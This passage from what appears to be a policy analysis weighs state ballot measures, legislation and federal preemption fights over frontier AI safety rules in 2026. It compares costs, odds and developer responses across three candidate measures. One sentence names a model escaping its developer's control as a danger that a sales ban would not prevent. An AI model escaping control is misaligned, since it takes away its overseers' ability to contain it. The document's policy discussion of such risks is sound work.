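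A later law can still have an effect if it requires more than earlier ones. Illinois kept the shared template but added the outside audit and stronger whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If developers follow one set of practices nationwide, the strictest state sets the standard. The audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

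An initiative could also protect an existing rule. California's legislature generally can't rewrite an initiated statute on its own, so voters there could lock in the main duties of SB 53 and prevent the kind of retreat that Colorado made. But this would also make it harder to fix an outdated definition.

Chatbot rules fall between Medicaid expansion and frontier safety plans in how much a second state's law adds. A company may turn on time limits and parental controls only for children in states that require them, in which case a second law protects children the first did not reach. The second law adds much less if the company finds it simpler to use the same settings everywhere.

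### Federal AI law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a statute that overrides state AI laws, and it rejected two attempts in 2025. In July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from the budget bill, and in December, House leaders left a similar provision out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state rules.

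President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. The order can't repeal a state law, but an opponent could warn voters in a small state that a measure might cost them broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's original one as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power.

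The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work, for up to 90 days at a time, on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

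Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, called for "floor preemption" instead. A federal floor would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place, much as the federal minimum wage does. July's version would void any new state law on these subjects, even a stricter one.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. They could attach AI rules to bills that must pass every year, suggested a policy analyst quoted in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The White House can also bargain, as it did in June when it offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan (2026),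 in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

### Would repeated wins move Congress?

A supporter of a multistate program could accept that a fourth frontier AI law would add little directly and still want it for its effect on Congress. Popular votes in Ohio, Missouri and Arizona would show members of Congress from those states that their own constituents want AI rules, more clearly than votes in the state legislatures would.

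The earlier campaigns give this argument limited support. The federal minimum wage has not risen since 2009 despite many state victories, and Senator Josh Hawley voted for the 2025 Medicaid cuts even though voters in Missouri, his state, had approved expansion. State cannabis programs did help loosen federal policy, but this took almost 30 years and happened mostly through executive agencies.

AI laws have influenced federal proposals much faster, without any popular votes. A bipartisan draft released in June 2026, less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, closely tracked the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). But the draft would also have blocked states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. More state laws give companies a stronger reason to seek a single federal law, and Congress could use that law to bar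 states from setting stricter rules. Minimum wage campaigns never faced this risk, because federal law lets states set higher minimum wages.

Trahan called for a floor 16 days after Democrats won the House. The timing suggests the congressional elections changed the bargaining more than another state law would have, though Trahan may have preferred a floor all along.

### Three candidate measures

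| | Chatbot protections for children | Transparency and incident reporting | Limit on dangerous development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High; voters can picture the harm | Medium; the duties are simple but their value is less obvious | Simple slogan, difficult definition |
| Likely opponents | Business groups and some technology companies; free speech groups if it requires age checks | Few for a copy of existing laws, more for stricter duties | Most large developers and their investors |
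| Enforceability by a state | Good; residents can complain and supply their conversations | Fair; officials can check deadlines and documents but depend on companies for much of the evidence | Poor for work done in other states |
| Exposure to preemption | Lowest | Highest under July's FRONTIER Act | High under the June draft, uncertain under the FRONTIER Act |

Chatbot protections would be the easiest to win and defend. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that protect minors, and Trump's executive order also suggests leaving child safety to the states. But a sponsor would need to word the measure carefully because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a rule on how companies offer chatbots is easier to preserve than one that requires changes to how they train a model. Congress also has at least five chatbot bills. A donor whose main concern is catastrophic risk would get only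 a small part of what they want, and would be hoping that the campaign builds an organization for later measures. Medical cannabis campaigns led to adult-use campaigns in many states, but a chatbot law could just as easily persuade voters that politicians have dealt with AI.

The remaining improvements to transparency rules are fairly technical. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A measure that shortened the deadline or extended Illinois's audits would add something, but it would be hard to advertise in an interesting way. If the measure was stricter than the federal rule, a federal floor would leave it in place, but a federal ceiling would void it.

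A limit on dangerous development comes closest to what many people worried about catastrophic risk want. It could bar companies from expanding a system's abilities without permission, as one of the unsuccessful California filings proposed. The drafter would first have to define "dangerous." Existing laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold would become a poor guide if companies learned to build equally capable models with less computing, and it would be hard to update if it were written into a state constitution.

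States also have trouble controlling work done elsewhere. A sponsor could avoid part of this problem by writing a measure that regulates sales. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Proposition 12, a California initiative that bars the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farms in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. A state might similarly bar the sale of a model that had failed a safety test. But a sales ban would not prevent dangers that arise before a model is sold, such as theft or the model escaping its developer's control.

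July's preemption clause doesn't mention limits on development, so a court might let a state limit stand. But it might instead find that the limit interfered with the commerce secretary's emergency powers. The June draft was clearer and would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated model development.

### Dividing $40 million

Donors with $40 million for a ballot measure that would create a new safety requirement for frontier AI could spend it all in a large state such as California or divide it among five small states.

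Petition costs vary widely by state. Campaigns in 2024 paid an average of $14.87 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia's *2024 ballot initiatives reach record-high cost per signature* (2024). At that price, the 546,651 signatures for a California statute would cost about $8.1 million, and the 17,508 for a South Dakota statute about $260,000. California's most expensive petition of 2022 cost $18.8 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measures cost per required signatures analysis*.

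In this example, the large-state sponsor spends $10 million on the petition, $25 million on the campaign and $5 million on defense. Each small state gets $8 million, with $1 million for the petition, $4 million for the campaign and $3 million for defense. The large-state measure has a 30% chance of qualifying, winning and surviving, and each small-state measure has a 50% chance, close to the odds in the earlier cost examples. The large state has 12% of the country's population and each small state has 1%.

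The expected-cost formula used the number of people a law would reach. For AI safety measures, that number depends on how developers respond, so the table shows each plan's expected benefit as a share of what a secure nationwide rule would achieve.

| How developers respond | One large state | Five small states |
|---|---|---|
| They comply only in states with the law | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| They comply nationwide for the large state but only locally for small ones | 30% | 2.5% |
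| They comply nationwide for any state | 30% | 97% |

The last figure is the chance that at least one of five independent measures succeeds. If developers would change their national practices for the large state, the five small campaigns are the better choice only if the chance that developers would do the same for a small state is above about 29%.

That threshold depends on the other guesses. If the five small measures would all succeed or all fail together, because they share a message and a legal weakness, the threshold rises to 58%. If heavy opposition halves the large-state measure's chance of success, it falls to about 13%. The risk of federal preemption affects both plans about equally, so it matters more for deciding whether donors should spend the $40 million than for deciding where.

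Ballot measures in small states can still face rich opponents. A 2020 oil tax measure in Alaska attracted $22.6 million in total contributions, according to Ballotpedia's *State ballot measure campaign finance analyses*. AI companies could afford similar campaigns in several states at once.

A developer's response probably depends on how much the law burdens it. A company that already reports incidents within 72 hours could easily meet a 48-hour deadline everywhere. If a small state required it to delay its best model, it might stop offering the model there. Small states are therefore better places to add easily met requirements to existing rules, while a burdensome limit needs a market that companies would be unwilling to leave.

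The table also shows why copying the existing laws would be a poor use of $40 million. If each law has the 20% risk of failure assumed earlier, all three would fail only 0.8% of the time. A measure that copied them would make a direct difference only in those cases, so the figures in the last two rows would fall almost to zero.

### Spending on legislation or candidates instead

Legislatures have produced every frontier AI safety law so far. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert 2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers modeled theirs on New York's and California's, as part of an eight-bill package, after industry lobbyists urged them to adopt a common standard. Industry support made the bill easier to pass but may also have kept its requirements modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Both states allow initiatives, so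 a sponsor could try the legislature first and turn to a ballot petition if that fails.

The November elections made this route more attractive. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, Lau and colleagues report. Legislators can also correct a bad definition the next year, though they can weaken a good one just as quickly.

In Washington, donors could focus on the wording of preemption. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress will impose a ceiling that voids state safety laws. A lobbying effort that cut the chance to 20% would raise the expected value of every such law, existing or future, by one-seventh, which no single state campaign could do. The effort might still achieve nothing, since *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by September 2026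 and none had reached the floor. Trump's veto also limits what can pass. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the veto as a reason to write lighter rules.

Spending on candidates can change who writes those rules, but the results are less certain than with a ballot measure, which becomes law if it passes. A candidate who wins may have other priorities or sit in the minority. Tax law also bars public charities from supporting candidates, but lets them spend a limited share of their money on ballot measures, which count as lobbying.

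A ballot measure makes the most sense where a governor has vetoed a strong bill or legislators refuse to consider one. In California, a sponsor can withdraw an initiative before the election if the legislature passes an acceptable law. This gives the sponsor some bargaining power, provided it has enough money to convince legislators that the initiative will reach the ballot.
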